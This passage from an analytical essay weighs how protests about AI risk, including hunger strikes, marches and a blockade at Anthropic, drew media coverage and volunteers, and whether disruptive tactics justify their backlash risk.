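Protests can draw attention to an issue without a focusing event, so their effect is not strictly conditional on one. Reichstadter and Trazzi drew coverage of AI risk in 2025 without a major accident. Outside AI, Social Change Lab credits the British group Insulate Britain with greatly raising the profile of home insulation by blocking roads, its researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer. Home insulation had been getting little attention, and if attention saturates, protest should have its largest effect on such subjects.

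Saturation does not explain every case well either. The conference interruption spread widely in the same month as Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay. Saturation seems to fit the Anthropic blockade better, because reporters already had a rally, well-known speakers and the share sale to write about. The effect may therefore depend on what the other news is. The September speaker could use the break-in as an argument, while the people at Anthropic's door were competing with a financial story and a lawful protest about the same danger.

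A weaker version of the conditional possibility fits these cases best. Protest can draw some attention in any month, and it may draw more when there is a recent danger to talk about, unless a larger story about the same company crowds out the protest. The stronger evidence for this comes from recruitment and from what reporters wrote about the marches. The evidence on the amount of coverage is weak, because an additive effect would explain the two hunger strikes about equally well, and widely shared protests are easier to find than ignored ones.

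The case for disruptive protest is weaker still. PauseAI gained its 681 volunteers while opposing disruption, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called direct action "extremely counterproductive" because companies could use it to portray campaigners as criminals. He was predicting a backlash, not reporting a measured one. But if lawful groups can also turn frightening news into volunteers and coverage, a blockade has to achieve more than they do to justify the risk of a backlash.
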